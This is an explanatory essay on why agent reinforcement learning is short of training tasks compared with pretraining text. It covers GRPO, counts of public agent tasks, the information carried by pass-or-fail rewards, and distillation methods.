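# Data scarcity in reinforcement learning for AI agents

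## What pretraining and agent training each learn from

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using the result of each action, such as running a command or opening a web page, to choose the next. Most current agents are language models, which companies train in two main stages, usually with a shorter period of imitating worked examples in between. In pretraining, the model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The internet has trillions of words for pretraining but far fewer tasks that come with a place to attempt them and a reliable way to score the attempt. This shortage is the data scarcity of agent training.

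The shortage matters more now because the second stage has grown. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that companies mainly scaled up pretraining on internet text from 2020 to 2023 and also scaled up reinforcement learning in 2024. Toby Ord quotes him in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The Decoder reported that the researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks the main challenge now is to build a large, varied and high-quality set of environments for models to act in, much as earlier stages needed large sets of text.

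A single bug fix can illustrate both stages. Suppose a public library of date functions crashes on 29 February. A user reports the bug. A developer finds and corrects the faulty line, adds tests for leap years and merges the change into the project's repository, which stores the code and all its past versions.

### Pretraining on existing text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. During pretraining, a program gives the model the beginning of a passage, and the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model would give a slightly higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model originally gave that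 token, which is 2.30 for a probability of 10% and 0.69 for 50%.

The bug report, the discussion under it and the developer's correction are all on a public web page, so pretraining can use them like any other text. The model reads the report and the first half of the corrected line, then predicts the second half. The page already contains the right answer for this and every other token, so nobody has to write a question or grade the reply.

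That is why the method scales so well. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it pretrained a model on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, mostly from the web. It used about 100 million tokens for each adjustment of the weights, which comes to roughly 450,000 adjustments. Most of the human work was selecting the data, which included filtering out machine-written text that repeated what the corpus already held, removing duplicates and adding recent code.

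If the model would have edited a different line of the date library, the page doesn't show what would have happened next. The online overview *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes this as a problem with fixed datasets, which capture one course of events and none of the consequences of other actions an agent might take. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that pretraining compares each output with a fixed answer, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes.

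### Agent training on attempts and scores

Agentic reinforcement learning uses different parts of the same bug's record. The format comes from *SWE-bench* (2023), a test of coding models that links bug reports and feature requests on the code-sharing site GitHub to the changes that resolved them. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, but not the developer's correction. The developer's tests are hidden from the model and used to grade its solution. Before they are used, the tests must fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code, as *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes. *SWE-bench* was designed to measure models, and in 2023 the model Claude 2 solved only 1.96% of it. Researchers have since used the same format for training.

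*MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained gpt-oss-20b this way, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published. For each attempt, the system started a container, a sealed-off computer system that held one repository with the bug still in it. The model got the bug report and a single tool, a command line. The container ran each command the model wrote, and the system added the output to the text the model read before writing the next one. On the date library, the model might search for the right function, call it with 29 February, read the crash message, edit a line and try again. When the model stopped, a grader (the program, model or person that scores an attempt) ran the hidden tests in the same container and returned 1 if they passed and 0 if not.

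A rollout is one complete attempt of this kind, from first action to score. Luo and colleagues collected eight per task and ran each in its own container, so that rollouts couldn't edit the same files and distort each other's scores. The training algorithm updated the model's weights after every batch. Over 60 updates, the success rate rose from about 0.11 to about 0.43. The model's average output grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens as it learned to investigate longer before changing any code.

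The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, because its actions consist of tokens and any change in its weights changes their probabilities. The *reward* is the number that the grader returns. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected reward. In the bug-fixing setup of *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), the agent may take up to 50 actions and receives a reward of 0 or 1 only at the end.

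### From scores to new weights

A bare 0 or 1 does not tell the training algorithm which commands were any good, or even whether a pass was impressive. The most common answer is to compare rollouts with each other. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method under the name group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect, and judges each attempt against that estimate. GRPO drops the second model. It samples a group of rollouts on the same task and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each rollout then gets an *advantage*:

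advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight rollouts repair the date library, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each failed one has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. Other results for a group of eight are as follows.

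| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The algorithm assigns a rollout's advantage to every token the model wrote in it. It raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It also limits how much an update can improve the objective by changing any single token's probability, and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. Giving every token in a rollout the same advantage is crude, because a pointless command in a successful rollout gets the same +1.73 as the edit that fixed the bug. Across many tasks, though, pointless commands also appear in failures, while useful habits such as reproducing the crash before editing appear more often in successes and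 so become more likely overall. If all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round.

Developers disagree about the division. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it gives extra weight to tasks that nearly every rollout solves or nearly every rollout fails. With the division, a single success in eight rollouts counts 2.65 times as much as a success on a task that half the rollouts solve. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the ratio is 1.75. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* both only subtract the mean. Developers have been more likely to keep the comparison within a group. DeepSeek, for example, still used GRPO to train the mathematics, coding and agent specialists behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

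### Four things called data

The amount of data in pretraining is measured by one number, the count of tokens. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent training has no such number, because "data" can mean environments, tasks, rollouts or rewards, which are produced in different ways and cost different amounts.

The *environment* consists of the actions available to the agent, the state they change and the rules for how it changes. For the date library, the environment includes the container, the installed software, the files and the command line. Each environment is built from a *world*, which is a distinct repository, website or application. Many environments can share one world. The 128 coding environments that He and colleagues used came from only 11 repositories.

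A *task* is one goal in an environment, with its starting state and its grader. Here it is the bug report, the buggy version of the code and the hidden leap-year tests. The number of tasks per environment varies a lot. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for the research group Epoch AI. They found that a copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one. They also found that people use "task" and "environment" loosely. DeepSeek, for example, defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system together, so one developer's count of tasks may not be comparable to another's count of environments.

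*Rollouts*, by contrast, come from the model itself, so eight more attempts at the leap-year bug take some computing time but no human effort. *Rewards* are automatic too, since the grader that scored the first rollout can score the thousandth. But more rollouts on the date library only add attempts at the same bug.

Environments, tasks and graders have to come from other sources. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a shared interface with which a training program can start an episode, submit an action and get back an observation, a reward and a signal that the episode has ended, whether the agent is playing a word game or arranging a meeting. Someone must still decide which actions are valid, what the agent may see and what counts as finished. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* puts a typical existing test of agents at a few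 dozen to a few hundred handwritten tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. Even when AI models do the writing, prices differ widely. For work with a small model, He and colleagues list about $4 for a generated environment, 15 to 21 cents for a generated task and 2 cents for a rollout.

Robots lack a ready-made corpus even for pretraining, because their observations and motor commands were never recorded at internet scale. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) reports that there is several orders of magnitude more web image, text and video data available than robot action data, which remains expensive to collect.

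### When data are the limit

Data are the limit if spending money on more tasks or environments improves the agent more than spending the same amount on compute, such as more rollouts per task, or on a larger model. The improvement has to appear on tasks outside the training set, since an agent can get better at the tasks it practises without getting better at anything else. The number of training tasks alone does not show whether an agent has enough data.

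He and colleagues quantified this comparison. They measured how success on unseen tasks changed with the number of environments, tasks and rollouts per task, and with model size. They then put a price on each and calculated the best way to split a fixed budget among them. At the best split, an extra dollar brings the same gain whichever of the four it is spent on. They estimate that a developer whose budget doubles should use about 27% more environments, 21% more tasks, 9% more rollouts per task and a model 20% larger.

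They then tried the recipe on a model with 14 billion parameters (weights). Putting nearly the whole budget into rollouts gave a success rate of 42.9%, while the recommended split of the same budget gave 51.3%. A developer following the first plan was therefore short of data as the test defines it. At the smallest budgets in the study, however, the competing plans finished within about one percentage point of each other, which suggests that the shortage begins to lower success rates only as budgets grow. It is uncertain how far this applies to the leading companies, because their models are far larger than any in the study.

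DeepSeek's experience seems to point the same way. The company left its training algorithm unchanged for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* and credits essentially all of the gains from this stage to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks and environments. This compares data with algorithms, but not with compute. In the same report, scores were still rising as DeepSeek put more compute into reinforcement learning, and the report does not show whether data or compute gave more improvement for the money.

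He and colleagues think "scarcity" is the wrong word, since AI models can now generate practically unlimited tasks and environments. They think developers should worry about where to spend. The test allows for this view. Tasks that cost almost nothing can still leave an agent short of data if they teach it very little, and a few hundred excellent tasks may be enough for a developer who cannot yet afford the compute to use them up.

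## How large the two stocks of data are

Recent models have learned from 30 to 45 trillion tokens of existing data, and there is probably several times that much usable public text. In July 2026, one company gathered about 365,000 open agent tasks. The time a person would need to write the text or do the tasks gives a rough way to compare the two. One person would need about a million years of nonstop writing to produce a current pretraining corpus, and a few decades of work to do the open tasks.

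### Text for pretraining

About 39 trillion of DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens come from text alone, based on the ratio in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* of seven tokens of text-only data to one token of data that includes images. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a corpus of similar size, with 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, papers and news, none of which Microsoft generated with a language model. Microsoft then added 3.55 trillion tokens in a later phase weighted towards science, mathematics and code. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, learned from 300 billion tokens, a hundredth of Microsoft's main corpus.

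Epoch AI's latest estimate of the stock of public human-written text, from June 2024, is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, *Will we run out of data?*). It excludes text too poor to train on and allows for repetition, since a model can train on the same text several times with little loss of benefit. The estimate is therefore the number of tokens a developer could usefully train on, which is larger than the number of good tokens people have written. DeepSeek's 39 trillion tokens of text also include repeats, so the two figures are comparable. DeepSeek's total is about 13% of the central estimate, 39% of the lower bound and 4% of the upper bound.

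Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% chance that training runs would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. The date depends partly on how developers use their compute, because the same amount can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. The usual rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best result for a given amount of compute, but many developers go well beyond that because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The forecast is that the text would run out by 2027 if developers exceeded this ratio fivefold, and in 2025 if they exceeded it a hundredfold.

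Microsoft's model is a useful check. It was trained on about 860 tokens per active parameter (a weight it uses on a given token), four to nine times the ratio of 100 to 200 that Microsoft AI considers roughly best for its design. Even so, its training data came to only a tenth of the central estimate. But the forecast covers the very largest training runs, and the companies behind those rarely say how much text they use.

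The estimate has also changed a lot since 2022, when the same group thought there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers would exhaust them by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than hand-picked sources such as books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that models can train on the same text more than once raised it another two to five times. Most of the increase came from better use of existing text. In *AI in 2030* (2025), Epoch AI expected that data for the largest training runs of 2030 might be hard to find, but that machine-generated data, images and video should fill the gap.

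### Tasks for agents

The number of agent tasks is harder to estimate this way because most of them do not exist until somebody builds them. The best available measure is a count of the tasks that developers have released or disclosed.

Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) reports the largest count of open tasks. Prime Intellect, which sells computing infrastructure for training models, made 23 public collections of tasks available through one interface. The collections hold about 198,000 software tasks (mostly bugs to fix in real repositories), 28,600 tasks for an agent working at a command line, and 137,600 questions to answer by searching the web. The company calls all of these tasks "environments", but the search tasks mostly consist of a question and a grader, and the developer has to supply the search tool.

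The collection is less varied than its size suggests. Just over half of the tasks come from three sets: one of bugs that researchers inserted into working code, one of biomedical questions, and one of tables to fill in from the web. About 11,000 of the 365,000 tasks belong to benchmarks or test sets, which developers normally keep out of training so they can measure the result. Many other tasks are faulty. Of the 32,079 coding tasks in one set, only 6,275 are in the version that Prime Intellect checked and now uses by default.

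Some developers have disclosed how many agent tasks they used or built. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) lists the full training mix of an open model from Prime Intellect. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) breaks down DeepSeek's agent tasks by type. *SWE-Universe* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a system that turns changes to public code into training environments.

| Source | Agent tasks or environments |
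|---|---|
| Senghaas and colleagues | 2,200 search tasks; over 20,000 container images of code repositories |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 50,275 search tasks; 24,667 coding tasks; 5,908 tasks in a code notebook; 1,827 synthetic environments for other work |
| *SWE-Universe* | 807,693 coding environments |
| Microsoft AI | 265,617 coding tasks; 130,000 tasks using other software tools |
| Prime Intellect | 198,000 software tasks; 28,600 command-line tasks; 137,600 search tasks |

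If each environment or image counts as one task, the table adds up to about 1.7 million tasks. The number of distinct tasks must be lower, because the sources overlap. For example, the 2,200 search tasks behind INTELLECT-3 are also in Prime Intellect's collection, and several of the coding sets draw on the same public GitHub repositories. Developers also filter tasks to different standards. Microsoft had 745,452 candidate coding tasks before its last round of automatic checks and kept about a third of them, so a developer with looser standards could have reported a much larger number from the same material.

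The number of distinct environments is smaller still. Microsoft's coding tasks come from 94,044 repositories, or about three tasks per repository. Its 130,000 tool-use tasks share just over 150 environments, or more than 800 tasks per environment. These environments imitate services such as travel booking and inventory management.

Coding dominates these counts partly because many usable tasks already existed. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Meituan, explains that its developers could collect many complex coding tasks ready-made, but that suitable tasks for search and tool use were scarce or unusable in their existing form. Problems that a model answers in a single reply are much more plentiful than agent tasks. Microsoft extracted more than 5 million questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and science, from textbooks,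 papers, forums and other sources. That is about 12 times its number of agent tasks.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the strongest public models, mostly publish no counts. DeepSeek has also become less specific. It describes in detail how it made agent tasks for V4.1 but doesn't give a total. It does say that training needed millions of containers running at once, but many containers can hold attempts at the same task, so this is weak evidence of how many tasks there were. The private stocks could be much larger than anything in the table.

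### Both stocks in human time

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compared text with training tasks by how long people would take to produce the text or complete the tasks. They run Mechanize, a company that builds and sells training environments and would profit if AI developers decided they needed many more. Besiroglu also helped produce Epoch's text estimate.

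Their figure for GPT-3's 300 billion tokens is tens of thousands of years of writing. At three quarters of a word per token, that corpus has about 225 billion words, which would take someone typing 40 words a minute 94 million hours to write. That is roughly 10,700 years without a break, or 47,000 working years of about 2,000 hours each. Doubling the typing speed halves both numbers, so "thousands to tens of thousands" is a fair description. Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens would take a hundred times as long, or about 1.1 million years without a break and 4.7 million working years.

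For reinforcement learning, Barnett and colleagues based their estimate on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. They wrote that it trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems and assumed that a person would need five minutes for each, for a total of 50,000 hours, or 5.7 calendar years (25 working years). They estimated that this training used about 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations. Using as much compute for reinforcement learning as leading companies then used for pretraining would take about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times more. If the tasks grew in proportion, a developer would need enough to occupy a person for about 6,000 calendar years. Barnett and colleagues rounded this up to 10,000, saying that only the order of magnitude was likely to be right.

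The figure of 600,000 is a mistake, however, because *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses it for a different stage of training. After a first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model answer a large set of questions several times each and kept the correct answers. This produced about 600,000 worked examples for the model to imitate. Several could come from the same question, and many were about code. The paper lists the problems for reinforcement learning separately: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, 15,000 logic puzzles and 8,000 bugs to fix, for a total of 88,000. DeepSeek also used 66,000 general prompts to train the model to be helpful, with a second model judging the replies.

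Even the corrected count is uncertain, because another part of the same paper implies a larger count. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version that used only reinforcement learning, with 10,400 updates of 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions in all. It describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which would mean about 208,000 different questions. The table below shows the calculation for each count, with the same five minutes per problem and thousandfold increase in compute.

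| Problems in DeepSeek's training | Time to do them: calendar years | Working years | Time after a thousandfold increase: calendar years | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 (Mechanize's figure) | 5.7 | 25 | 5,700 | 25,000 |
| 208,000 (implied by the number of updates) | 2.0 | 8.7 | 2,000 | 8,700 |
| 88,000 (listed in the paper) | 0.84 | 3.7 | 840 | 3,700 |

With the right inputs, Mechanize's method gives between 840 and 2,000 calendar years of tasks, well below its 10,000. The original essay compares the 10,000 years to the effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. But people normally count such effort in working years, while the essay counts task time in calendar years, and 10,000 calendar years are about 44,000 working years. The corrected range of 3,700 to 8,700 working years is closer to the size of one such project.

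I don't put much weight on the exact range, because different assumptions could move it either way. DeepSeek made 16 attempts at each question, while Microsoft makes up to 128. With 128 attempts per task, a developer could use the same compute on an eighth as many tasks, or roughly 100 to 250 calendar years' worth. If DeepSeek used less compute than Mechanize supposed, the increase needed would be more than a thousandfold and the number of years would rise. Five minutes is also a guess, and probably too short for the olympiad problems in the set.

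The open agent tasks fall short of even the lower estimates. If each of the 365,000 tasks took a skilled person an hour (an assumed figure), they would total 42 calendar years, or about 180 working years. That is 2% to 5% of the corrected requirement at 16 attempts per task, and about 17% to 40% at 128 attempts.

### Many attempts, few tasks

Measured in tokens, agent training does not look short of data at all. Suppose a developer makes 64 attempts at each of the 365,000 open tasks, and each attempt runs to 50,000 tokens:

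365,000 tasks × 64 rollouts × 50,000 tokens ≈ 1.2 trillion tokens

That is four times GPT-3's training corpus, and it comes from about 23 million rollouts. It is still under 3% of DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens, but the developer could close the gap without new tasks by attempting each existing one about 2,500 times.

DeepSeek's training had the same imbalance on a smaller scale. The company drew 332,800 questions to train R1-Zero, and the model generated 16 answers to each, or about 5.3 million in total. The questions contained much less text than the answers. The 26,000 mathematics problems in *DeepSeek-R1* average 122 tokens, so they total 3.2 million tokens, about as much text as 25 or 30 novels.

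Extra attempts help up to a point, since a model may solve a problem on its fortieth try after failing the first 39. But with ten times the compute, the developer in this example could make 640 attempts at each task and would still have 365,000 tasks.

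## How much a single attempt can teach

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took ten seconds or ten hours. Pretraining gets about three bits from every token. By this count, the scores from 64 attempts at each of the 365,000 open agent tasks contain at most about three megabytes of information, while a current pretraining corpus contains about 17 terabytes. These totals don't measure how useful each bit is. A model that already has most of a skill can improve a lot from very few bits, and methods that get more bits out of each attempt don't always produce a better agent.

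### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A less likely answer carries more information. If a model assigns probability p to a token and that token comes next, the token carries −log₂(p) bits, which is 1 bit at 50%, 3 bits at 12.5% and about 10 bits at 0.1%. This quantity is also the prediction error that pretraining reduces, in different units.

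Toby Ord compared pretraining with reinforcement learning in an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. If a model assigns equal probability to each of 50,000 to 100,000 possible next tokens, seeing the correct one provides about 16 bits of information. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11 bits. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, because the model can already predict much of the text from context.

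A score can only be a pass or a fail. If the model passes a task with probability p, the score carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a pass rate of 2%, a pass is a surprise worth 5.6 bits, but it happens once in 50 attempts, and each of the 49 failures is worth only 0.03 bits. The average is 0.14. The most a score can carry is 1 bit, at a pass rate of 50%, which is one reason developers choose tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

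| Pass rate | Bits per attempt, at most | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2% or 98% | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.011 | 88 |

The model also has to write the whole attempt before it gets the score. Ord considered 10,000 tokens a reasonable length for the reasoning models of the time, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than pretraining. For agent tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guessed a million tokens, which gives at most 0.000001 bits per token. The gap grows as developers train agents on longer work. Ord expects this to make the gains from reinforcement learning narrower than those from pretraining.

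The totals differ even more than the rates. At 64 rollouts per task, the 365,000 tasks produce 23 million scores, or at most 23 million bits. DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens, at 3 bits each, hold about 1.35 × 10¹⁴ bits, nearly six million times as much.

If scores carry so little information, reinforcement learning should only need to change a model slightly. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells access to training tools, tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on instead. The smallest add-on had about 3 million weights, compared with 8 billion in the model. Training on roughly 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplied at most 320,000 bits. As expected, training the add-on worked as well as training the full model. But small add-ons ran out of capacity when the company trained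 models to imitate large sets of worked examples.

### Why few bits can be enough

Ord himself raised some of the main objections. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. The information also differs in value, since whether an attempt worked is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of what pretraining teaches is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

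*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that replies to Ord, builds on the second objection. It points out that reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred updates and sometimes within ten, which would be almost impossible in pretraining. It also compares reinforcement learning with collecting a model's successful attempts and training the model to imitate them, which provides a signal on every token. If bits per token determined the result, imitation would work far better than reinforcement learning, but in practice it works less well. The post speculates that most of the signal in imitation is about incidental wording, while a score is only about success.

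The post slightly overstates its case in calling the score "all signal", since a model can pass once by luck. It also accepts an important part of Ord's argument, that a few bits are enough only if the model is already close to the behaviour developers want, and that no realistic number of scores could teach a model English. Developers therefore often add a stage of training on text that resembles agent work, so that some attempts succeed once reinforcement learning begins.

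In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fit the result of training into 26 bytes, which is the most striking evidence for this view. They start from a version of Ord's limit, under which the scores from k attempts at a problem contain at most k × H(R) bits, where H(R) is the average information in one score. They argue that this small signal is easy to separate from noise, because comparing many attempts strengthens the habits that help and cancels out irrelevant choices, such as wording. A model that imitates a worked solution has no such comparison, so it has to learn the wording along with the method.

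To test this, they restricted how much training could change. Their method replaces each weight matrix W it adapts with

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the main directions of the original matrix and the P's are random matrices that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many matrices share. In the headline experiment there were 13 of them, at two bytes each, for a model with 7.6 billion weights (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). The model practised on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, three times over with four attempts at each problem. That makes 90,000 scores, or at most 90,000 bits.

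| Numbers trained | After reinforcement learning | After imitating worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| About 120 | 95% | 84% |

Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same accuracy. On six tests that included competition problems, training 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement from training the whole model.

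Some of the headline gain probably has little to do with reasoning. For the six tests, the paper takes its untrained baseline from another study, where the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K. Training 13 numbers raises that to 91.8%. The lower starting point of 76% may partly reflect how the model formatted its answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. The comparison with imitation is also imperfect, since the worked solutions came from the dataset and not from the model.

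The result means that Ord's ratio overstates data scarcity when the model has already learned the skill in pretraining. The experiment covered only mathematics problems with one answer each. An agent learning how an unfamiliar accounting program behaves needs information that its weights may not contain, so the shortage of bits could matter much more in that case.

### More detailed scores

The simplest way to learn more from a rollout is to give partial credit. If ten hidden tests check the repair of the date library, the grader can return the number that pass. This score has 11 possible values, so it can carry up to log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits. Ord notes that a 32-bit score could carry up to 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

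A grader can also score individual steps. *Agent World Model* (2026) checks the format of every tool call and ends the rollout with a reward of −1 if a call is malformed, which saves the computing time the rest of the attempt would have used. These checks teach less as the agent improves. Once 99% of calls are correctly formatted, each check provides only 0.08 bits of information.

A value function, such as the second model in PPO, can also give credit to individual steps. If its estimate of the chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when a command reproduces the leap-year crash, that command earns a credit of 0.4, even if the attempt later fails. The value function learns its estimates from earlier scores, so it adds no outside information, but it uses the information in those scores to credit the steps that mattered. Value functions were central to earlier game-playing systems, but they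 do worse than simple comparisons between rollouts with language models, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*.

GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, assigns credit to individual steps by also comparing the actions that different rollouts took from the same state. *EnvRL* (2026) reports results for both methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, GRPO reached 72.8% and GiGPO 86.7%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GRPO reached 56.8% and GiGPO 67.4%. Both environments are small enough that rollouts often pass through the same state, which would happen less often in a large code repository.

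### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation replaces the grader with a stronger model, called the teacher. The model being trained, the student, makes its own attempt, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token in the same place. The token's reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is −2.30. A 10,000-token attempt gets 10,000 rewards, and the teacher can compute them in one pass without waiting for the attempt to finish.

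The student could copy the teacher's attempts instead, but then it would never practise recovering from mistakes that the teacher doesn't make. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the main difference between the two methods.

On-policy distillation can require much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen team for a small model that began at 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In a more controlled comparison, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50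 to 100 times less compute.

In another run, the student made 5,120 attempts at a single problem, a limit from calculus, and came close to the teacher's score on AIME. One task was enough because nearly all the information came from the teacher. But the teacher had learned from a full set of problems, through the sparse scores that distillation avoids. On-policy distillation therefore reduces the need for tasks when a better model exists, but it helps much less with skills that no model has yet.

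Distillation can also make up for a weakness of very small updates. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) found that reinforcement learning with few trainable parameters often gives poor results because the reward is so sparse. The firm now trains a teacher with no limit on size and distils what the teacher learned into an update of a few kilobytes.

### A model as its own teacher

When there is no stronger teacher, a model may be able to use error messages to teach itself. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called SDPO, in which the model attempts a programming problem and the environment returns the failed test or the line that crashed. The same model then recomputes the probability of each token in its attempt, given this feedback and a successful attempt at the problem if it has made one. Tokens get a negative advantage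 if they become less likely and a positive one if they become more likely.

On recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO, compared with 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. It still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token-level judgements into one number per attempt, so the feedback seemed to help even without assigning credit to individual tokens.

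These results have not held up well on new problems. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) noticed that the original experiment trained and tested on the same problems and held back only some of the test cases. They repeated it with half the problems set aside. The table gives the change in percentage points after 200 updates.

| Model | SDPO, practised problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
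|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Models trained with SDPO had mostly learned the answers to their training problems. The two Qwen models also did better with GRPO on the practised problems after about 160 updates, but the original comparison had stopped at about 80. In science, training on one subject with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects and on tool use by 7 to 17 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly.

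One likely cause is that a model writes too confidently once it has seen the answer. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that training can damage reasoning when it suppresses expressions of doubt, even if every example is correct. A student model that stops writing "wait" may also stop going back to check. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) identify another cause in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*. Plain self-distillation treats passed and failed attempts alike, so it rewards failed ones too much. The token-level signal provides thousands of judgements per attempt and was meant to improve on the single pass-or-fail result. Their version uses that result to adjust the signal, and it did better on mathematics and on unfamiliar tasks.

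### Learning from what the environment returns

A rollout also contains text that the model didn't write, such as crash messages and test results. Standard training never teaches the model to predict this text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the practical problems of training, defends leaving it out when models are learning to imitate worked examples. It warns that a model trained to predict a tool's output learns to make up the output instead of calling the tool.

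In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) train the model during reinforcement learning to predict what the terminal returns, alongside the usual training on scores. This needs no extra rollouts and also works on failed attempts, which matters because often fewer than 15% of their smaller model's attempts succeeded.

The environment's output holds far more information than the score. On one set of tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model's error on terminal output averaged 0.24 (about 0.35 bits per token) before training. At that rate, a 10,000-token rollout with 4,500 tokens of terminal output holds about 1,600 bits. Training with ECHO reduced the error to 0.07, so most of this information was learnable.

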